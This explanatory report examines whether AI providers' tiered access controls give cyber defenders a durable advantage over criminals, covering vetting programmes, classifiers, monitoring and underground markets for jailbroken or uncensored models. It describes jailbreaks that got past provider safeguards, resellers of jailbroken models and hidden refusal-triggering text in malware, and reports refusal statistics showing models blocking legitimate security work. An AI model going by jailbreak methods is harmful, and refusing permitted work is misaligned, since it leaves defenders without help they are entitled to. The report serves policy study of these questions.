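# Do AI Providers' Access Controls Give Defenders a Lasting Advantage over Criminal Users?

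## What is claimed for provider access controls?

Access controls are the checks and limits a company places on the use of its AI model. The company may ask customers who they are, block requests that look harmful, monitor accounts and ban those that abuse the service. Since early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which run some of the most capable models (frontier models), have also given vetted security workers versions of those models that refuse less. Their reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or to break in through it. If that skill will spread anyway, it matters who has it first, and the providers think their controls can put defenders, the people who protect computer systems, ahead of criminals.

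### Two ways to reach a model

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, which developers call parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Most users never have a copy of the model itself. They use it through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own or rented servers and sells access. A person types into the provider's website or app. A program uses an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one piece of software sends requests to another. The program includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer to charge. In both cases, the request goes to the provider's machines and only the answer comes back. Sometimes users get access through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected organisations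 access to the model Claude Mythos Preview, offered it through Anthropic's own API and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The other route is to download the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then run, copy and alter these open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, lists their attractions: users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, pay only for computing, and rely on a tool that no provider can change or withdraw. Some companies also host an open-weight model and sell access to it. They can check their customers like any other provider, but a customer they turn away can download the same model and run it independently.

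### What a provider can control

The lightest identity checks require only an email address and a means of payment. The most intrusive are know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the kind that banks carry out before they open an account. For an organisation, these can cover its legal status, its security practices and the background of the staff who will use the model.

Safeguards work on the requests themselves. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate programs that read inputs or outputs and block what looks dangerous. Users can sometimes get past both with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. Providers also monitor accounts for patterns that no single request reveals, such as a suspicious series of questions, and can ban those accounts.

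Tiered access gives better-verified users a model that refuses less or can do more. The case for it is that the wording of a request may not show whether the user is a defender or a criminal. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code. The programmer who maintains the code and a thief who wants to exploit it can send identical requests. A filter that sees only the words must either block both people or serve both, but a provider that knows who is asking can treat them differently. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), for instance, the default model declines to write a working demonstration of a published flaw, while the version for verified defenders writes it.

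Almost none of these controls work on a model that has been downloaded. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on the provider's control over access to the model, as AISI points out, so nobody can impose them on a copy that runs on a private machine. Identity checks fail too, because users no longer have to go through the provider. Refusal training is part of the weights, so a downloaded copy keeps it, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily. The result is called an uncensored fine-tune, an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. A provider that discovers a weakness in a hosted model can fix it the same week or withdraw the model, but a developer cannot fix or recall copies that people have already downloaded.

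### The claim at its strongest

A verified defender gets a new capability months before it becomes common, and with fewer refusals. A criminal has to wait until an open-weight model matches it, pay someone who has obtained an account, or open an account and risk the provider noticing and keeping the evidence. Providers also subsidise defenders. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and related participants, and OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work when it launched its own programme.

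This claim is comparative, which makes it harder to refute than it may look. It can be true even if some criminals reach frontier models, so long as defenders gain more than criminals do over the same period. An anecdote about a gang with a stolen account would therefore not settle whether it is true.

Both companies also argue that defenders should get access first because exclusivity will not last. OpenAI expected many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, to become broadly available soon, and concluded that its best tools should go to defenders first. Anthropic gave similar reasoning when it held back Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws. It expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. On this view, the controls mainly set the order in which people get a capability that nearly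 everyone will eventually have.

OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a guide to finding and fixing flaws automatically, adds two reasons to expect defenders to make better use of the interval. Defenders can give AI agents direct access to their own source code, which an outsider often lacks, and they can use frontier models while attackers make do with widely available open-weight ones. Only the second advantage depends on access controls, and it assumes that attackers are confined to open-weight models, which is not true of an attacker who uses somebody else's frontier account.

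Most of what providers have published on the subject concerns break-ins and software flaws. Criminals also use AI for other things, such as fraud, and a fraudster who needs a convincing letter has no use for a software flaw. An argument about one kind of crime therefore doesn't necessarily apply to others.

### Where the idea comes from

Differential access is the strategy of shaping who gets AI capabilities, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that they coined the term in *Asymmetry by Design*, a May 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. The report was partly a criticism of developers, who at the time tended to restrict a capability according to the harm it could do, without asking which defenders could safely use it. It proposed that developers weigh both the potential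 harm and the defensive use, and it described three approaches that range from open to closed as capabilities become more dangerous.

Promote Access suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available and encourages defenders to adopt them. In the report's example, many start-ups and established vendors get early access to models so that they can build security products for energy companies, such as tools that detect threats or find badly configured machines. Identity checks are light. Getting cautious, understaffed operators to use the products is a bigger difficulty than keeping people out.

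Manage Access suits capabilities in the middle of the range, which are useful enough to share widely but risky enough to monitor. The example is a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real. Filters block most users from requesting one, but independent security researchers may do so if they pass a KYC check and accept closer logging of their activity. Anthropic's current arrangement for security teams is of this type. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes its three tiers.

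Deny by Default is for capabilities that could, for example, give a poorly resourced criminal group the powers of a state's hackers. The developer restricts them to a select few defenders or, in the extreme case, to itself and governments. Even then, defenders are meant to benefit. In the report's example, the model's owner stages mock attacks, of the kind a hostile state might attempt, on important organisations and tells them what it found, without ever handing over the model.

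To choose among the approaches, the report suggested using a model's skill as a proxy for its risk, on a scale from no ability to that of a well-resourced state. The highest score in any area sets the rating, so a model that is mediocre at most hacking tasks but excellent at one is rated excellent. The report also considered how securely the prospective user could handle the tool and how much other people depend on that organisation. A maker of operating systems scores high on both counts. A small water utility may matter a great deal to its town but handle a dangerous model poorly, so the report would often reach it through a security vendor.

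Real programmes do not always fit a single category. The 2025 report placed a small coalition of organisations central to the software supply chain under Manage Access, and Ee and Kraprayoon observe that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all on their list, became Glasswing partners. Yet Anthropic said at the launch that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, which puts the original Glasswing fairly close to Deny by Default. The report had described the approaches as a continuum and said that developers might blend them.

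### Two meanings of "durable"

Anthropic presented Glasswing as a step toward "giving defenders a durable advantage". Two months later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it hoped for "a permanent advantage for defenders". OpenAI has been more guarded. Its October 2026 policy proposals, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describe a "defender's window", a brief period in which the advantage is "meaningful but potentially temporary". These predictions differ, and "durable" could describe at least two of them.

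In one sense, a durable advantage is a single head start that lasts for years. Exclusive possession of a model seems unlikely to provide this, since Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months. The advantage would have to come from what defenders did while they were ahead, such as fixing a software flaw everywhere so that a criminal who gets a better model the following year can't exploit it.

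In the other sense, each head start is short, but a new one begins with every generation of models. By the time criminals have the equivalent of last year's model, defenders have this year's. Whether that produces a continuous lead depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose that a new frontier model arrives every *g* months and that criminals get its equivalent *L* months after its release. If *L* is at least as long as *g*, defenders are always at least one generation ahead. If *L* is shorter, they are ahead for *L* months in each cycle and then level for the remaining *g* − *L*. With a new model every ten months and a delay of six, criminals would be level with defenders for four months out of every ten. (The figures are invented, and generations differ in how much they add.)

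Each new head start also requires new work from defenders. OpenAI shows this with a chart of three curves, which it labels as illustrative and not based on measurements. The curves represent frontier capability, widely available capability, and the defences organisations have put in place. The defender's window is the gap between the second and the third. On the chart, defences stay flat until organisations adopt continuous, automated repair, and they keep rising with the frontier only if the effort continues. So the window could shrink because defenders were slow, even if a provider kept its full lead over open-weight developers.

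### What has to be true

In either sense of "durable", the claim needs three conditions to hold at once:

1. The controls keep criminals away from the strongest models, or at least delay them.
2. The controls let defenders in.
3. Defenders turn the time they gain into protection.

To keep criminals out, a provider needs both a good filter on its own website and secure accounts for approved defenders, since those accounts reach the most permissive models. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, note that restricting a model to selected defenders creates a high-value target, and that the arrangement's security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner organisation. Even if the provider's controls hold, they delay criminals only until an equally capable open-weight model appears.

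Letting defenders in can conflict with keeping criminals out. A provider that demands more proof of identity will turn away more impostors, but also more honest researchers who have no company behind them. A provider that relaxes its filters to avoid frustrating security workers also relaxes them for any criminal who has passed the vetting. Tiered access is meant to ease this trade-off by varying the strictness by user, and its success depends on whether the provider can distinguish defenders from criminals.

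Whether defenders turn extra time into protection is largely outside the provider's control. Some researchers call the interval before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer, and Ee and Kraprayoon argue that defenders will waste it unless somebody organises three kinds of work. Triage means deciding which defenders need help first. Translation means making a raw model into a tool that suits a particular setting, such as a hospital network that runs day and night. Distribution means getting the tool to organisations that lack the staff to install it. A hospital with access to a frontier model is still not protected if it has nobody to act on what the model finds.

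## How do identity-checked programmes work, and whom do they leave out?

OpenAI began in February 2026 with a scheme that any security worker could apply to join. Anthropic began in April by giving its strongest model to a short list of organisations it had chosen. By late 2026 each company had several access levels, and only organisations could reach the higher ones. The rules are public and detailed enough to show what each company checks and what it takes on trust.

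### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme started with two routes. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals when they used GPT‑5.3‑Codex for security work. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI still forbade approved users to steal data, create malware or test a system without authorisation.

Ten weeks later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with extra tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Members of the highest tiers would get GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of the general model GPT‑5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. It could also examine programs in compiled form, the form a computer runs, which helps analysts who have a suspicious file but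 not its source code.

OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as proof of identity, that software could increasingly apply without a person judging each case. A broad programme more or less has to rely on automatic checks anyway, because no company can interview thousands of applicants.

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the tiers' present names. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security research. By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That is clearly more than the hundreds of teams in April, though the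 two counts use different units and OpenAI has not said exactly how many people use the programme.

An individual can apply only for Blue. Before the identity check can begin, OpenAI requires a paid plan, a physical security key and a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security. The programme is unavailable in some regions. Applicants who fail may get another attempt, but customer support cannot overturn the result or explain the checks behind it.

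OpenAI has tightened its login rules in steps. According to Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI*, individuals with access to the most capable models first had to turn on Advanced Account Security by 1 June. OpenAI then added the physical key, and existing members had until 1 October to register one. The key holds a passkey, a cryptographic secret that replaces a password. Phones and password managers can also hold passkeys, but they may copy them to other devices, so OpenAI requires at least one passkey that cannot leave the physical key. A member's second sign-in method may still be an ordinary passkey, so members must have a physical key but apparently don't have to use it each time they sign in.

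OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different path for organisations. The organisation fills in a form, and Persona, an outside verification service, emails its contact to verify the business's identity. OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is suitable, and for which tier. After approval, an administrator must still switch on access for particular staff or a particular software project. Red also requires single sign-on, so that staff log in through their employer's system. By default, the newest specialised model, GPT‑6 Cyber, accepts requests from software only if they come from internet addresses the organisation has registered.

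### Anthropic's route from Glasswing to open applications

In June Anthropic released two versions of one model so that it could also serve customers outside Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners.

Fable 5 has classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user is told. Anthropic tested the cybersecurity classifiers on a set of hacking tasks, with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests outright. The model made no progress on any of the tasks, though nobody in the test was trying to evade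 the safeguards.

Because the public model, Fable 5, and the restricted one, Mythos 5, differ only in their safeguards, a good enough jailbreak of Fable gives an outsider something close to Mythos. Within weeks of the launch, a jailbreak had prompted US export controls and Anthropic suspended both models, so vetted defenders lost access along with everyone else. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned around 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

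Anthropic already had a programme that lowered safeguards for approved security workers, but until October it covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now sets out three tiers, and all of them include Mythos:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals may apply.
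- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. It allows up to 75 users.
- **Specialized Access** is for the same kind of testing on systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. It allows up to 25 users.

An individual who wants Defense Access must show a physical passport, driving licence or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. It declares that its staff sign in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

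Red Team Access also requires evidence of competence. An established testing firm can cite a professional accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past twelve months. Every applicant at this tier also declares that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation in depth.

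The target decision time is two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, although high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier.

### The rules for the newest models

OpenAI tightened access as its models grew stronger. GPT‑6 Astra, released in September, was the first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on the company's own scale of hacking ability. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and would open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak. OpenAI has kept the strictest rules for its successor, GPT‑6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the company's newest pair, released in November,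 as one underlying model with two sets of permissions.

| Level | Who can have it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no approval | Ordinary customers | GPT‑6.2 Astra with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna, but standard safeguards on GPT‑6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT‑6.2 Astra, and access to GPT‑5.6 Cyber |
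| Daybreak Red with a further approval | Selected organisations | GPT‑6 Cyber |
| Anthropic, no approval | Ordinary customers | Claude Fable 5.2 with cybersecurity safeguards |
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Claude Mythos 5.2 for defensive work |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Claude Mythos 5.2 for authorised attacks and for writing exploits |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Claude Mythos 5.2 for testing critical systems |

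The two companies have almost swapped positions on access for independent researchers. In April, Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally, but a researcher with a passport and a paid plan can now apply to use its successor for defensive work. OpenAI argued for broad access from the start, yet it applies the same safeguards on GPT‑6.2 Astra to individuals it has fully verified as to people it has never checked. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue members.

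Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that Google also offers vetted defenders its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon without the cybersecurity restrictions, through its Fairwind Program. Shao also reports that OpenAI gave GPT‑6 Cyber to only a handful of customers at first and planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks.

### A chosen few, or many by degrees

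A provider that picks fifty organisations by hand can get to know each of them, but one that admits five thousand applicants has to rely on its vetting procedure. Suppose, for illustration, that in both programmes an average of one in every thousand applicants admitted is an impostor. The group of fifty will probably contain none (the expected number is 0.05), while the group of five thousand will contain about five.

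How much a few impostors matter depends on the harm they could do. If defenders' gains and criminals' gains both grow with the number of users, the benefits of admitting five thousand people seem to outweigh the harm from five impostors among them, and the case for broad access is strong. If one person with the model could do severe damage, the number of impostors matters more than their share of users. Both companies seem to reason this way, since each admits many people to its lower tiers and few to the highest.

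Restricting access to small groups also has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that it divides organisations into those that have the best AI and those that do not. It also makes a developer's claims hard to verify, because few outsiders can test the model. As of June, neither company had a concrete strategy for the triage, translation and distribution that Ee and Kraprayoon call for.

Providers can also spread the benefits of a model without giving users direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the greatest danger because users can steer the model towards harm, while customers who receive only a finished result, such as a fix for a flaw, have much less room for misuse. The company therefore began running Mythos 5 inside its own code scanner and working with security firms to build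 it into theirs. A hospital, for example, could then benefit from Mythos without sending it requests.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning to outside customers. A security firm may apply to use the model for client work if its own staff operate the model and review everything the client receives. It may also apply to sell a defensive product in which customers can neither instruct the model nor read its raw answers. Products that let customers prompt the model are not yet eligible.

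### What an identity check establishes

An identity check ties an account to a person or company at enrolment. If Anthropic compares a passport with a live selfie, it learns that the passport's holder was probably in front of the camera. The check makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new email address, and it gives investigators a name to start from if somebody traces an attack to the account.

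Even this first step can go wrong. OpenAI found and corrected a technical fault in its verification of individuals, then removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and invited the users to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. It has not said what the fault was or how many accounts it affected, so it is unclear whether the fault let in anyone who should have been kept out.

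An identity check doesn't show who is using the account afterwards. A colleague may borrow the approved user's computer, and a thief who takes over the account also gets its approved access. Hardware keys and phishing-resistant logins make accounts harder to steal, but they don't stop a member from deliberately letting someone else use one.

With organisations, the provider relies even more on trust, because it does not check most of the users itself. Anthropic verifies the business and the person who applies. An administrator then adds colleagues, and the organisation is responsible for making sure they meet the security requirements. On Anthropic's Team plans, access extends automatically to every user in the organisation. A valid API key also does not prove who is directing the program that uses it. For Defense Access, Anthropic's developer console accepts only keys that expire within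 seven days. It accepts no keys for the two higher tiers.

Purpose is even harder to establish. Both companies allow members to test only systems they own or have permission to test. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, but that confirmation is only the applicant's word. A penetration tester with genuine certificates could use the same account to break into a former employer's systems, and the information collected at enrolment would not reveal it.

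### When the provider cannot see the requests

If the provider cannot tell from enrolment what a member intends, it has to monitor what the member does. That is difficult when the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider keeps no record of requests and answers. Security teams have a legitimate reason to want such an agreement, because their requests may describe unrepaired flaws in their own systems.

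OpenAI warned in April that its permissive models might come with limits in such cases, and also when customers reached them through another company's platform, where OpenAI might know less about the user, the setting and the purpose of a request. It has since made the rules more specific. Software projects that use GPT‑6 Cyber with zero data retention generally need an additional arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

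The two companies have treated Amazon's cloud service Bedrock differently. When OpenAI's August models arrived there, customers still needed OpenAI's approval but did not have to share their data with it. HKU SPACE's *Accelerate cyber defense with OpenAI and AWS* (2026), apparently a copy of Amazon's announcement, says that Amazon would keep traffic flagged by its classifiers for up to 30 days and process it automatically. Customers could ask for no retention. Under those terms, OpenAI decides who gets access, but Amazon, if anyone, holds much of the evidence of what they do afterwards.

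Anthropic wants a person to be able to review automated warnings. Bedrock does not yet support this, so Anthropic offers its verification programme there only to organisations that already have an exemption from data retention. This is odd, because Anthropic has agreed not to keep those customers' requests. Elsewhere, its default since June has been to require 30 days' retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. It has promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it.

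### What refusals cost defenders

Defenders complained about refusals throughout 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many faced high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI has published some figures from an internal test of how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login.

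In that test, GPT‑5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, then the specialised model for the most trusted users, completed 57.3%, and its successor, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, completed 95.0%.

OpenAI chose requests that a cautious model ought to treat as potentially harmful, so these refusal rates don't represent everyday security work. One example asks for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's saved cookies. A tester might want this for an exercise, and a thief would want it to break into accounts. The test also measures whether a model responds to a request, not how good its answer is.

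Still, the figures show that Blue changes almost nothing for this kind of work, because it removes the filters around the model but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. For months, even the researchers OpenAI trusted most had a model that refused more than four in ten such requests, a problem OpenAI acknowledged when it released the replacement. The 95% rate would also apply to an impostor who got into a Red account.

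Anthropic's main figure is that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company also said they would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5*, an account of the launch by the security firm CovertSwarm, objected that for people who do security work "that 5% is the job". The arithmetic supports the objection, because a low overall rate is compatible with near-total blocking for one profession. If one session in thirty concerned security and Fable passed every one of those to the weaker model, that would affect only about 3.3% of all sessions.

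Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 blocked fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards still intervened more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. The company deliberately kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Both companies warn that even verified members may still find permitted work blocked.

Attackers could in principle also exploit refusals. A defender who uses a model to analyse malware has to show it the hostile code, and whoever wrote that code can include text designed to trigger a refusal, which might stop the model from finishing its analysis. Defenders with a permissive model would be less exposed to this than those with the ordinary version, which is what most organisations have.

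### Defenders without access, or without staff

The security requirements are sensible, because an approved account is worth stealing, but they also exclude some organisations. An organisation that cannot replace its keys every week or vet its staff will not qualify for the higher tiers, even though it is likely to need help badly.

Small organisations often rely on outside firms for security, and those firms need approval in two stages. Anthropic tells an organisation that uses outside testers to have the testing firm apply. The firm must first qualify for a tier and then obtain separate approval for client work. OpenAI restricts ordinary Daybreak access to a member's internal use and directs firms that serve customers to a partner programme. A two-person consultancy that looks after a dozen local clinics could therefore qualify for access but not be allowed to use it for those clinics.

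Other organisations could get access but could not do much with it. Ee and Kraprayoon call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations". They run old systems that they cannot easily interrupt, and they compete for security staff with banks that pay more. Many were protected because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets. If AI makes attacks easier, that protection weakens whether or not these organisations have access. Commercial vendors have little reason to build products for them, since the market is small and fragmented.

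Organisations outside the United States face additional barriers. Ee and Kraprayoon found the first Glasswing group heavily weighted towards large American firms. The US government still takes part in reviewing applicants for Specialized Access, the tier into which Glasswing members are moving. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in a version from earlier in October, says Anthropic may turn an organisation down for reasons that include its legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, whereas OpenAI counts defence and law-enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

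Each of these conditions may be reasonable. A state that can force a company to share its login, for example, could use a defensive tool for attacks. But the conditions can also exclude a hospital because of its country's laws, which the hospital cannot change and which do not make its patients any less exposed to criminals.

### The providers' answer

In September OpenAI responded by committing $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help for defenders with few resources, including water and electricity companies, local governments and community banks. It aimed for them to use this within six months. The scheme starts in the United States, and OpenAI said it intended to include partner countries in the following weeks.

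Part of the scheme addresses the shortage of staff. A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which American public agencies share warnings and help one another after attacks, gives an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders access and guided training. OpenAI has also gathered utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia to work with its tools. But it has not said how much of the billion is for people who can help and how much is for use of its own models. For comparison, Ee and Kraprayoon cite an American government programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals alone, with replicas of hospital networks to test them on.

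Anthropic has focused more on products that defenders already use. It offered $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source software, and its own scanner now runs on Mythos 5 for Enterprise plan customers. OpenAI is doing something similar through partner companies, which offer more than 35 products and services that contain its Daybreak models.

This is probably the most promising way to reach a small hospital, because the vendor is vetted and supplies much of the expertise. But it reaches only those who buy such products, and Ee and Kraprayoon's point about vendors' incentives also applies. A security company will add Mythos to the tool it sells to a large bank well before it designs one for a rural water plant.

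## What do criminals buy and use on underground AI markets?

A criminal who can't pass a provider's checks, or doesn't want to try, can find many sellers of AI that supposedly refuses nothing. These sellers advertise on underground forums, in chat channels and sometimes on the open web. Most deliver somebody else's model under a new name, and a few deliver nothing.

### What is for sale

One common product is a commercial model sold under a criminal brand. The seller has access to a provider's model, adds instructions meant to jailbreak it, and charges people to use it through the seller's own chat page. Customers' requests still go to the provider's machines. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes one such service, which the security company ThreatDown investigated in 2026. It advertised "no filters, no guardrails", offered five price levels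 and came up in Google searches. ThreatDown found it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok.

Other sellers start from an open-weight model. Some offer an uncensored fine-tune, and others only instruct the model to play a part. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reported on a "hacker AI" whose source code had leaked. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and researchers at ITMO University examined the code and found an ordinary open model from Mistral, with instructions to pretend it had no restrictions. It answered questions by summarising public articles on computer security. The advert had promised automatic network scanning and viruses that change their own code, but neither feature existed. More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 had paid.

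The same study found sellers charging $60 to $700 for general-purpose models passed off as attack tools. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) reports that ordinary subscriptions cost $20 to $50. Experts cited in Ведомости's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) say that buyers are overpaying for normal, safe models.

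Criminals can also buy services for particular crimes, which can run on either kind of model. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) describes a seller offering software that phones victims in several languages and talks to them like a person. It also describes programmers who would set up a private model for customers without the hardware or the skill. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes voice bots for telephone fraud, and a market for stolen company data whose operators said they used machine learning to pick out the valuable files. Sophos did not verify the sellers' claims.

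Buyers can also get stolen access to a mainstream model instead of using a criminal brand. Google's analysts have seen such access on sale at up to 97% off, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026).

### WormGPT and the models behind the brands

WormGPT, the best-known criminal AI product, went on sale in 2023 and received a lot of press coverage. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) traced two cryptocurrency addresses that its seller used and found 84 payments, worth $28,325 in total, between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That is a good return for eight weeks, but it represents at most 84 sales. The researchers paid for WormGPT but never received access, and forum users complained of the same thing.

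WormGPT's creator closed it in August 2023 under pressure from publicity, though payments continued into September. Other products have since used the name, which Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey by a security company, describes as a generic trademark for unrestricted AI. These copies share no code with the original, and many are wrappers (thin programs that pass requests on) around models such as Grok or Mixtral. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a survey by Ciancaglini and Sancho for the security company Trend Micro, describes one operation that used the name to seek investors. The operation claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, a figure the two researchers doubted.

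None of these sellers seems to have built its own model. At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found no home-grown models running on criminals' own machines, and they think the reason is mostly economic. Training a competitive model takes enormous computing power, large amounts of data and rare expertise, so it is far cheaper to exploit research on which legitimate companies have already spent billions of dollars.

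Even sellers who claim to run their own models may depend on mainstream providers. One service, at $300 a month, advertised an uncensored model running on its own hardware. Ciancaglini and Sancho concluded that it was really sending requests to one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google, through channels that hid where the requests came from. The claim is a sensible selling point because no provider could monitor a model on the seller's own machines. But the two researchers judged the uncensored models that anyone could download to be less powerful than the one this service was secretly using.

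Depending on a provider is risky for the seller. On 4 January 2024 OpenAI retired two old models, apparently without criminals in mind, and three of the products Lin and colleagues had studied stopped working. A new kind of malware, which gets new code from a model while running, has the same weakness. Once a provider notices, it can revoke the API key inside the malware, which cuts off every copy with that key. The malware could download a whole model instead, but Ciancaglini and Sancho point out that a file of more than 10 gigabytes is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

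An open-weight product has no such weakness, so it matters which kind criminals use more. Ciancaglini and Sancho say that jailbroken access to commercial models dominates. But BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026), an analysis of underground posts by a Russian security company, found that about 70% of the uncensored models on offer were open models fine-tuned to produce malicious content. The other 30% were public models with jailbreak instructions already in place. The two accounts may be compatible, because Ciancaglini and Sancho were describing the few sellers that had lasted, while BI.ZONE was counting free models as well as paid ones, half a year later. If open-weight products are taking a larger share of the market, though, providers will be able to shut down less of it.

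### How well the products worked in 2023

The most detailed tests, by Lin and colleagues at Indiana University, are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found only 25 that advertised AI services, for 14 products. They obtained nine of the products, two as free samples and seven by paying. Three other sellers took payment and sent nothing, and another refused to deal with the researchers after they asked what the product could do.

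They also collected 198 free chatbots that people had set up for harmful purposes on two ordinary hosting sites, which brought the total to 212. On the site that published usage figures, these chatbots averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular chatbots with no harmful purpose.

The team tested each product with 31 requests taken from the sellers' own adverts. The requests were for malicious code, phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and fake websites. The researchers put each request to each product three times and checked whether the answer was in the right format, whether code compiled or a web page loaded, whether an email was readable, and whether common detection tools missed the result.

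Two of the nine products wrote malicious code that passed every check about two-thirds of the time, and two more did so about half the time. The other five succeeded in at most 22% of attempts, and the worst in 5%. One product's phishing emails passed 67% of the time, while four products never produced one that passed. Only one product could reliably make a phishing website. Price did not indicate quality, since a product that cost $120 a month was among the weakest and one that cost $10 was among the better ones.

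The researchers then installed a call-centre program with two published flaws and tried to break into it with the products' code. The nine products wrote 50 attack programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw, and another eight fetched the web page that described it. Some of the products' code broke into training software that is deliberately vulnerable, but the products couldn't adapt these textbook attacks to a real target.

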